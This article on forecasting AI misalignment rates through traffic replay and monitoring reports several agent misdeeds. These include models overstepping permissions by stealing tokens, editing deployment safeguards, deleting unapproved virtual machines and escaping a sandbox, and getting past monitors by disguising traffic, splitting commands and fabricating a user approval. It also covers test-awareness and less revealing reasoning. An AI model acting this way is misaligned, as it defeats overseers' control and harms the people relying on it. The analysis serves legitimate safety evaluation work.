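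This case is the method's best example of discovery and also its worst forecast. When GPT-5.1 answered prefixes from GPT-5's traffic, the habit appeared in the new replies, and Williams and colleagues conclude that their automated audit would have found it before launch. This supports the argument about coverage, because no one had to anticipate the behavior or write a test for it. But the habit was fairly common, and it was the only new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period. They call the finding "limited positive evidence" about how sensitive the audit is.

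The habit had fallen to 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted a further drop to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. In a sample of 700,000 replies, the predicted rate would give about 12 cases and the real rate about 246. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the simulation, with an error of a factor of about three.

### Where the errors came from

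A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r_c(5.4\to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r_c(5.4\to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4\to 5.4)}}_{\text{change in prefixes}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r_c(5.4\to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}}_{\text{replay environment}}.$$

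The left side compares the forecast with the real rate. In the middle term, the model and environment are the same and only the prefixes differ. In the last term, the model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so a gap between the rates suggests an effect of the environment. The two errors can cancel. If new prefixes doubled the forecast and the environment halved it, the forecast would match the real rate.

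The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from the production system, and they say they have since fixed this. Tools remain a harder problem, because a browser or a file system may not return today what it returned during the original conversation.

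OpenAI regards this as good news, because engineers can improve a replay environment more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. That seems right, but it also means the study's forecasts don't show how accurate the improved method is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from late April, still called the pipeline "experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI also suspected that its software for removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives for fabricated facts, perhaps more for some models than for others.

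The full split is available only after release, but a developer can estimate the environment's bias earlier by replaying the old model on its own traffic. For harassment, GPT-5.2's rate was 37.6 per 100,000 in replay and 56.0 in production. Scaling up the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the true 63.4. But the correction is unreliable. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, it improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged.

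### Drift within one deployment

Rates also change while the same model is in service. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with little data. For the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, but in the categories that varied most, the larger shifts tended to come with new models.

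This drift may arise partly because people ask for different things in December than in September, and partly because OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were running. Chance probably also plays a part. If the weekly figures came from the main sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, each of its seven or so weeks had around 27,000. A misbehavior with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would then produce one or two cases a week, so the measured rate could easily double or halve with no underlying change.

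A published rate is an average over a particular period. If a new model's rate is 20% below its predecessor's, the difference may come from the weeks each sample covered. Replaying the same prefixes through both models removes this source of difference.

Drift also affects the choice of sampling window, the period from which the prefixes come. A long window includes more kinds of conversation and evens out seasonal patterns, while a short, recent one is more likely to resemble the traffic the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues used long windows (GPT-5's ran from August 7 to November 11, 2025) and later concluded that recent data might have been better. However, a short window yields fewer conversations unless the developer samples more heavily within it, and having fewer conversations makes rare misbehavior harder to measure.

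Even recent traffic can't include uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can control a user's email and the old one couldn't, replaying old conversations gives the new model few chances to send something it shouldn't. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

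### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

Usage weighting helps only if the model behaves in the replay as it would in real use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues therefore compared real GPT-5.2 traffic, replays of it and several conventional tests on three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each interaction and classified it as real use or a test. One monitor searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment. Another looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone oversees or scores the model.

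| Interactions | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (a mathematics contest) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
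| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The classifier relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real traffic seem to have involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, and such requests do look like tests.

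GPT-5.2 recognized these tests almost perfectly, but it may not have behaved differently in all of them. Contest problems are easy to recognize, and the model rarely reasoned about oversight while solving them. The figures are more worrying for the scheming and reward-hacking tests, where developers most need to see natural behavior. In those tests, the model often thought about oversight unprompted, and monitors judged more often than in replayed traffic that such thoughts had affected its decisions.

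This comparison was an easy test of replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue from another model's replies and might notice the difference. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring, because replaying it on GPT-5.2's conversations gave a rate of 2.7 per 100,000 for reasoning that mentions being in an evaluation, close to the rate of 2.2 in real use. But even when a model can't tell a replay from real use, the replay can still produce a wrong estimate, as it did for calculator hacking.

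GPT-5.2 mentioned alignment tests 2.6 times as often in real traffic as in replays, so on this measure the replays looked more natural than the real traffic. In a forum discussion of the announcement by Williams and colleagues, one commenter attributed this kind of gap to tools that return errors or files that change unexpectedly, which can make a model suspect a test. Williams and colleagues also observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior, so if the commenter is right, the replays missed some of the situations most likely to cause it.

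## Chat, API, enterprise and internal agent traffic compared

The ChatGPT forecasts cover chat, where a model mostly writes replies for a person to read. The same model may also work inside another company's software, search an employer's files, or change code on its developer's own servers. It can fail differently in each setting, and its developer can see much more of what happens in some settings than in others.

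| | Consumer chat | API | Enterprise | Internal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The general public | Other companies' software | Customers' employees | The developer's own staff |
| Typical work | Questions, writing, advice | Automated tasks, products built on the model | Documents, email, business software | Programming and research |
| Permissions | Few, such as web search | Whatever the customer's software allows | Shared files and work accounts | Code, internal services, computing clusters |
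| What the developer can see | Conversations, for research only if users agree | Requests and replies, but not what the software does next | Often little, depending on the contract | Nearly everything, including the model's reasoning |
| Failures it tends to show | Disallowed content, false claims about work done | Bad responses to unusual instructions | Leaks, messages sent without approval | Exceeding permissions, destructive commands |
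| Failures it tends to hide | Damage to outside systems | Harm further downstream | Anything the contract keeps private | Harm to vulnerable users, help for malicious ones |

The columns overlap because outside customers also use coding agents such as Codex, with permissions like those in the last column and privacy terms like those in the middle two.

Companies use the API largely to automate work. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 classified 77% of API use as automation, in which the customer hands over a task, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of API traffic and 36% of app traffic. When software acts on a reply that nobody has read, a mistake can affect more of the later steps before anyone notices it.

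The developer may not notice either. It can see a model request a payment through the API, for example, but not whether the payment went through. How far back it can look depends on its data-retention terms. The newsletter Natural20 reported that Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for safety monitoring of Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of its June 2026 flagship, and described this as unusual.

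### What the ChatGPT sample left out

Williams and colleagues left out Enterprise, API, Codex and employee traffic, as well as Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of the user's history. They also left out conversations with attached files because of technical limits in their data processing, and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

These gaps could matter even for someone interested only in consumer chat. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for medical, sexual or legal questions that they don't want on record. The study also left out conversations with attachments, where a model might misquote a contract or follow malicious instructions hidden in a PDF. If excluded conversations made up 30% of consumer use and misbehavior were three times as common in them as in the rest (both numbers are invented), the true rate would be 60% above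 the measured one.

A comparison between two models is less affected, because the same exclusions apply to both. It would still not show a new model's improvement or decline if that occurred mainly in work with files.

### One model behind an app and an API

An app and an API can produce different rates even when people send them the same prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports tests through both the API and claude.ai, the company's chat app. The app adds a system prompt with safety instructions, which improved the model's handling of harmful requests. In multi-turn tests about biological weapons, the model responded safely 89% of the time in the app and 73% through the API, so it failed about two and a half times as often without the app's instructions.

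The instructions had made little difference to the previous model, which scored 92% in the app and 94% through the API. A factor for converting API rates into app rates would therefore have become inaccurate after one model generation. All four figures come from tests that Anthropic designed to be difficult, so none of them estimates how often the models fail in ordinary use of either product.

The app may also send a request to a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that when Fable's classifiers detect a high-risk subject such as cybersecurity, the app passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The API does not do this by default. In an automated audit of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the version with these fallbacks behaved slightly worse than the new model alone, because the older models answered some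 requests that the new one would have refused. A misbehavior rate for Fable in the app therefore includes some responses from Opus.

### Simulating the tools

Agent traffic is harder to replay than chat traffic because an agent's commands depend on outside files and services and may change them. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

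Williams and colleagues had a second language model stand in for the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes the output that the real tool would probably have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical command can return an identical result, including a temporary service failure;
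- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator can run commands that need no outside access;
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the start of a session followed by two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated one half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% when it had all of it. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions also gave misbehavior rates similar to the real ones. This is better evidence here, because a session can look realistic and still produce the wrong rate.

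The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is probably also when a new kind of misbehavior is most likely to appear.

### Sol and Astra on 54,218 coding tasks

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on past Codex tasks from its own employees, using simulated tools. OpenAI kept tasks that had at least one tool call and whose conversation and files it could reconstruct. For each of the 54,218 tasks, both models produced the final turn from the same earlier conversation, using the real Codex software and their own system prompts.

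A monitoring model then assigned each result a category of misalignment and a severity from 0 to 4. Most misaligned behavior in this setting is minor, such as overstating confidence or success. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking, disabling monitoring and uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Severity 4 means the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen its monitor assign that level only by mistake or in artificial tests.

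| Result on the 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sessions whose reasoning shows awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra's rate of misbehavior at severity 1 or 2 is more than 200 times its rate at severity 3 or above. Someone could accurately report that Astra misbehaved in about 14% of tasks or in fewer than 0.1%, depending on the severity threshold they chose.

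The serious cases mostly involve an agent doing too much to finish its assignment. An employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another employee asked for an emergency deployment from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. A third wanted an hourly helper to fix failing tests, and Astra let the helper take every available action in its connected services without approval.

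The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 107 serious flags in total. If the flags are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. The reduction is therefore statistically significant, but "half as many" is approximate. However, flags for searching for credentials were more frequent with Astra.

Misbehavior may not have fallen as much as the number of flags did. The monitor judged misalignment from the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found elsewhere in its testing that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. This matters most for deception and concealed uncertainty, two of the categories that fell, because the final reply may look the same whether or not the model knows it is misleading. It matters less for actions like deleting a database, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can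 catch many kinds of highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning.

### Did Astra behave well because it suspected a test?

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. The gap was much smaller in the ChatGPT replays, where simulated and real conversations looked about equally natural to the model. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, its true rate of serious misbehavior could be higher than 0.063%.

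OpenAI checked this by dropping every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, a slightly larger reduction than before. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The check can't rule out unstated suspicion, which is a real possibility for a model whose reasoning has become less revealing.

OpenAI puts more weight on its realism test, in which the simulated Astra session fooled a judge 42.6% of the time. Its reason is that the original traffic came from several models, so the 0.76% is not a clean baseline. That objection is fair, but the two figures measure different things. The judge compares two finished sessions and tries to pick the real one, while Astra sees a single session from the inside and may notice something odd without a comparison. Sol showed awareness less than a third as often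 as Astra on the same tasks with the same tools, so part of the gap presumably comes from Astra itself.

### From OpenAI's staff to its customers

OpenAI cautions that the coding results should be read mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, "rather than as a direct measure of external deployment safety". Its employees know the models well and have little reason to attack them. They also give agents access to sensitive systems and often use the highest reasoning settings, which can make a model more persistent. Misbehavior rates in customer traffic could therefore be higher or lower than the internal rates, and the internal data can't show which.

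The sample also leaves out internal tasks whose files and conversation OpenAI can't reconstruct. Reconstruction may fail more often for work spread across many machines and services, where an agent has more opportunities to break something.

The upgrade from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice of population can matter. In OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT traffic for the GPT-5.6 card, Sol misrepresented whether work was complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. In the replay of internal coding work, Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of Sol's actual use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size, so the simulated tools alone do not explain the coding result.

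In one internal case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find machines with the names it was given, so it chose three others without asking, killed their active processes and removed working files. A model has few chances to make a mistake like that in ordinary chat. OpenAI suspects that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI employees use widely. It also notes that system prompts urging persistence can strengthen the effect.

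The two replays mostly measured different behaviors, so their results don't contradict each other. But a single claim that Sol was "better aligned" or "worse aligned" than GPT-5.5 would have misled one group of users.

### What developers find in their own agent traffic

Developers also monitor the agents their staff already use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026. After each session, GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agent's tool use and reasoning and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

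*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered an alert at the highest level. The most common problems were working around restrictions, deceiving users and concealing uncertainty, each in less than 1% of traffic.

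A thousand alerts in at least ten million sessions is a rate of 0.01% or less. Sol's rate of serious flags in the later replay was more than ten times that, but the two rates don't fairly compare Sol with the models before it, because the replay covered only tasks with tool calls and OpenAI was by then tracking 11 categories of misalignment instead of 6. It is also unclear whether a "moderate" alert in March corresponds to severity 3 in September.

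Some of the misbehavior depended on how OpenAI had set up the agents. In one case, an agent met an access error and tried to evade suspected security software by splitting its commands into small, innocent-looking steps. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had inadvertently encouraged such workarounds. Revising the instructions made the behavior less frequent but didn't eliminate it. A customer who gives the same model different instructions might see this failure more often or not at all.

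The monitor's miss rate is unknown. It flagged every case that employees had reported, but employees probably report mostly the obvious ones. Shapiro also reports that less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, mainly from custom or local setups, was outside the system's coverage. In 20 million sessions, 0.1% is 20,000, and if 5% of those had deserved an alert, including them would have doubled the number of alerts.

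Anthropic monitors most of its internal traffic too, and found that Mythos 5 sometimes circumvented restrictions, read instructions as granting more permission than they did, or fabricated security-relevant information, each in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, the model disguised its web traffic to get past a network proxy after writing in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls. In another, it invented a user message approving a change to an experiment, then made the change.

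For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports a figure below 0.01%, for cases that included working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic gave the same ceiling for Claude Opus 5, released between the two. Because the ceiling is the same for all three models, it doesn't show whether the behavior is becoming rarer.

Readers also can't treat the Mythos 5 figure as the rate in employees' everyday work, because the monitored traffic combined ordinary use with evaluation transcripts. Evaluations that tempt the model to misbehave would raise the rate, while large batches of routine benchmark problems would lower it. Some of Anthropic's most striking examples came from evaluations. In one capability evaluation, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files it needed, so it planted a script that would give the model access and then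 delete itself, and openly told the user what it had done.

Counting by completion also makes the rate look smaller. A completion is usually one model output, so at 0.01% per completion, about 3% of runs with 300 completions would contain a case if cases were independent. The real share should be lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and cases tend to cluster. Still, "under 0.01% of completions" is not necessarily better than Astra's 0.063% of tasks.

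Internal monitoring can't cover what happens on other organizations' computers. A partner testing Fable 5.1 for Anthropic caught it using a security flaw to read files outside its sandbox, then found that Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. When OpenAI launched Astra, it extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools. This could eventually let OpenAI measure misbehavior rates for customers' agents without extrapolating from its employees' use.

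### When the mix of traffic changes

A developer that combines all its traffic into one rate can see that rate rise while every part of the product gets safer. Suppose misbehavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 chat interactions and 200 of every 100,000 agent interactions. If agents handle 5% of the traffic, the overall rate per 100,000 is

$$0.95\times10+0.05\times200=19.5.$$

If agents come to handle 20%, the rate rises to

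$$0.80\times10+0.20\times200=48,$$

though the model hasn't changed. Now suppose a successor is 20% better in both kinds of work, with rates of 8 and 160.

| Overall rate per 100,000 | 5% agent work | 20% agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 19.5 | 48.0 |
| Successor | 15.6 | 38.4 |

If the successor is released as agent work grows from 5% to 20%, the published rate nearly doubles, from 19.5 to 38.4, even though anyone using the product as before faces a lower risk.

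Direct standardization removes the effect of the changing mix. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates between countries with different age structures, by applying each country's rates to the same standard population. For AI models, one chooses a fixed set of traffic shares $w_k^*$ and applies it to every model *m*:

$$r_m^*=\sum_k w_k^*\,r_{m,k},$$

where $r_{m,k}$ is the model's misbehavior rate in traffic of kind *k*. With 5% agent work as the standard, the comparison is 19.5 against 15.6. With 20%, it is 48 against 38.4. Either way, the successor is 20% better.

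One can also split the rise of 18.9 between the new mix and the better model, but the split depends on which change is applied first. Applying the new mix first adds 28.5, and the better model then subtracts 9.6. Applying the better model first subtracts 3.9, and the new mix then adds 22.8. Both calculations are correct, so a developer that attributes a specific amount of a change to "more agent use" should say which order it used.

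The choice of standard mix was harmless here only because the successor improved by the same proportion everywhere. If its chat rate instead halved to 5 while its agent rate rose to 240, a pattern somewhat like Sol's, the ranking would depend on the mix. With 5% agent work, its total would be 16.75, lower than the old model's 19.5. With 20%, its total would be 52, higher than the old model's 48. The ranking flips when agent work reaches about 11% of traffic. In that case, the separate rates are more informative than any standardized total.

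Standardization also corrects only for the chosen categories. If agent tasks become longer, or customers start giving agents access to their bank accounts, the agent misbehavior rate may rise within a category that looks unchanged. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer cases, which makes rare misbehavior harder to measure. New uses are also a problem, because the old model has no rate for tasks it was never given.

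OpenAI compared Sol and Astra by replaying the same 54,218 tasks through both models, so a difference in the tasks people bring to each model can't explain the result. This is the extreme case of giving each category the same weight for both models, since each task is in effect its own category. Comparing the two models' live traffic would not have ruled out that explanation, because people may save their hardest work for the newest model.

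The chat and agent rates also need a common unit before anyone combines them. Counting an agent's actions instead of its tasks would change the agent rate and make agents' share of the total much larger.

Finally, a standardized rate describes a fixed traffic mix that may no longer exist. In the first example, the successor's rate of 15.6 per 100,000 on the old mix is useful for judging whether the model improved, but incident staff should plan for 38.4 per 100,000, the rate in the traffic they will have.

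## Whether results on one population carry over to another

A developer with a test result usually wants to know about a different population, most often real use after release. The rate itself might carry over, or the direction in which it changes from one model to the next, or the ranking of several models. The rate carries over from population *A* to population *B* only if a model misbehaves about equally often in both. The direction can carry over under much weaker conditions. If every model's rate in *B* were a hundredth of its rate in *A*, the rate in *A* would be a very bad forecast for *B*, but an increase in *A* would still mean an increase in *B*. A ranking carries over if the direction does for every pair of models.

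The weighted sum gives a condition for this. If a new model changes the probability of misbehavior in scenario *x* by Δ*p*(*x*), the rate changes by

$$\Delta r=\sum_x w(x)\,\Delta p(x).$$

If a new model misbehaves less in every scenario, its overall rate falls however the scenarios are weighted. But two sound tests that weight the scenarios differently can show opposite changes in the overall rate when a model improves in some scenarios and gets worse in others, like the successor that improved in chat but got worse at agent work.

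### Hard prompts from real traffic

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are messages from real use that led earlier models to misbehave. Sol's 5.2% failure rate on sexual content came from a set of this kind. Because the prompts come from real users, Williams and colleagues treat them as a strong example of conventional testing. They compared the prompts' predictions with those from replayed traffic for nine categories of disallowed content.

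The raw rates don't carry over, and no single conversion factor would correct them. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the sexual-content prompts, about 61 times its production rate, and on 16.9% of the violence prompts, more than 1,200 times its production rate. The ratio also differs between models. For hate, it was about 1,000 for GPT-5 and 120 for GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate conversion for each category:

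$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta,$$

where *x* is the share of hard prompts a model fails and *q* is its production rate. If the slope *α* is 1, doubling the test failures doubles the predicted production rate. If it is 0.4, doubling them raises the prediction by about a third, and if it is 0, the test result makes no difference. They estimated *α* and *β* from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's test score to get a forecast. That leaves three data points for two unknowns, so one odd result can tilt the whole line.

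| Category | Hard prompts failed, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast from hard prompts | Forecast from replay | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
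| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

(The last four columns give cases per 100,000 replies.)

Recalculating the fitted lines from the published rates gives a slope of about −1 for sexual content and −0.6 for violent wrongdoing, so in those categories the formula predicts better behavior in real use when the test score is worse. Only non-violent wrongdoing has a slope above 0.5. GPT-5.4 failed more of the sexual-content prompts than GPT-5.2 did, so the formula predicted that the rate in production would fall sharply, but it rose.

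Replay had the lower error in six of the nine categories (*p* = 0.047 for the overall comparison). Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory, because they corrected the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Replay had won seven categories with the March forecasts (*p* = 0.13) and eight with the April ones (*p* = 0.006). The correction made the hard-prompt forecasts more accurate, so it worked against the team's own method.

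About 97% of replay's advantage comes from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts for non-violent wrongdoing or extremism, and the formula converted those perfect scores into predicted production rates far below the real ones. None of the earlier models had failed any of the extremism prompts either, so there was almost no useful data for that fit. The two methods were nearly tied across the other six categories. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would repeat GPT-5.2's rates would also have predicted better than the hard prompts did, by almost as much as replay.

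The direction of change carried over somewhat better. Across three launches, 13 production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so for 7. Replay was right in all five cases where the two methods differed, but three of those were extremism, where the hard prompts produced no failures and the study counted the tie as a miss. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing for both.

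So the hard prompts carry some information about large changes, as long as the models still fail some of them, but they are biased against the model whose failures were used to select them. Suppose two models each misbehave on 100 of 100,000 ordinary prompts, with 40 prompts in common. A test set made from the older model's failures gives it a failure rate of 100% and the newer model 40%, though they misbehave equally often in real use. Pooling failures from several models reduces this bias. Adding the new model's own failures after launch reduces it further, but too late to inform the release decision.

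### Old public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to release their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sampled about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each, and compared each model's failure rates with its rates in ChatGPT.

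The sample seemed likely to give poor results. People who volunteer their chats for publication may avoid sensitive subjects, and the conversations were two to three years old. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Rates estimated from WildChat roughly matched production rates. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 would give a forecast of about 24 or 4. Individual forecasts could be much further off. Across all five models, 95% fell within a factor of 11 of the production rate. OpenAI has better options, including its own past rates, but an outside auditor who would otherwise have no estimate would benefit from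 knowing whether a failure affects one reply in a thousand or one in 100,000.

Rankings were less reliable. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category by their WildChat rates and again by their production rates, and found an average rank correlation of 0.57 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). With five models, a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to getting seven of the ten pairs in the right order. Williams and colleagues found a similar result for their three models, where WildChat rates identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Both results are clearly better than chance, but someone using WildChat to choose between two similar models on one kind of misbehavior would be wrong about a third of the time.

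The overall correlation between WildChat rates and production rates was 0.65. Both this figure and the replay forecasts' 0.91 mix common failures with rare ones, so the within-category comparison is the more demanding test.

WildChat was least accurate on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agent work: false claims about tools, fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, calculator hacking, promises of background work, and claims that unfinished work is complete. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with the average error they report across all eight misalignment categories, a factor of 3.6, because six of those eight are the agent-linked ones. Perhaps a few very large errors dominate the first figure, and the second uses an average that gives them less weight.

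Either way, the weakness makes sense, because a model can't misreport the output of a tool it never calls, and WildChat conversations give it few reasons to call one. The production rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, so nobody has yet shown how well WildChat would predict rates in Codex. *ClawSafety* (2026) hypothesizes that safety in chat does not fully transfer to agents even when the model is the same, which would widen the gap further.

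Calculator hacking is a partial exception. GPT-5.1 did this on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in deployment, though the people who wrote those prompts had never used a model with this failure. When a new failure comes mostly from the model's training and ordinary questions can trigger it, even prompts from old conversations can reveal it.

Companies also usually hide a model's raw chain of thought from outside auditors. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Most of the increase came from concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

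### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models on a very different population. An auditor model receives a short instruction describing a situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and steers a simulated multi-turn conversation to see whether the tested model misbehaves. A judge model then scores the transcript on separate dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses 181 such instructions and cautions that scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because the share of instructions that could bring out a given behavior is "largely arbitrary". There is therefore no reason to expect Petri's absolute scores to carry over to real use, but its ranking of models might.

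Sheahan and Carroll compared the ranking of models by Petri score with a ranking based on WildChat. They took 10,000 WildChat prompts, collected replies from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. The Petri scores came from a chart in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), an essay by an Anthropic researcher. Across the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way.

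Some details of the comparison are uncertain. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer several model names in Leike's chart from release dates. Their judge might also favor OpenAI's models, which follow policies like its own. When they repeated the grading with OpenAI's o3 as judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 could easily share the bias. The match with Petri is more reassuring because it comes from a competitor's audit. Anthropic has since released a third version of Petri with an add-on that uses a model's real system prompt and surrounding software, so the agreement applies to an older version.

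WildChat results matched the Petri synthetic audit much better than they matched production rankings for OpenAI's own models, but the production comparison was harder. It ranked five models from one company on a single behavior at a time, often with few cases. The Petri comparison covered several companies and used one overall score per model, which is less noisy. Release dates could also account for part of the match with Petri. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025, and any two tests that detect this trend will rank most pairs of an old and a new model the same way. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test.

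### Two explanations, and how to separate them

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri, and say they are uncertain which is correct. WildChat may measure a broad safety trait that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or common failures may largely determine Petri's overall score. Petri's scenarios target behavior such as deception and resistance to oversight, but a model can also lose points in them for complying too readily, making things up or following instructions badly. Under the second explanation, the two tests agree because both measure ordinary quality, and WildChat's ranking is weak evidence about rare, serious misbehavior.

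Simple averaging could produce the second result. Suppose an overall score is the mean of two dimensions, overcompliance, which ranges from 0.10 to 0.50 among the models, and subverting oversight, which ranges from 0 to 0.02. Differences in subverting oversight can change the mean by at most 0.01, while differences in overcompliance can change it by up to 0.20. The overall score would therefore rank the models almost entirely by overcompliance, even if subverting oversight was the reason for the audit.

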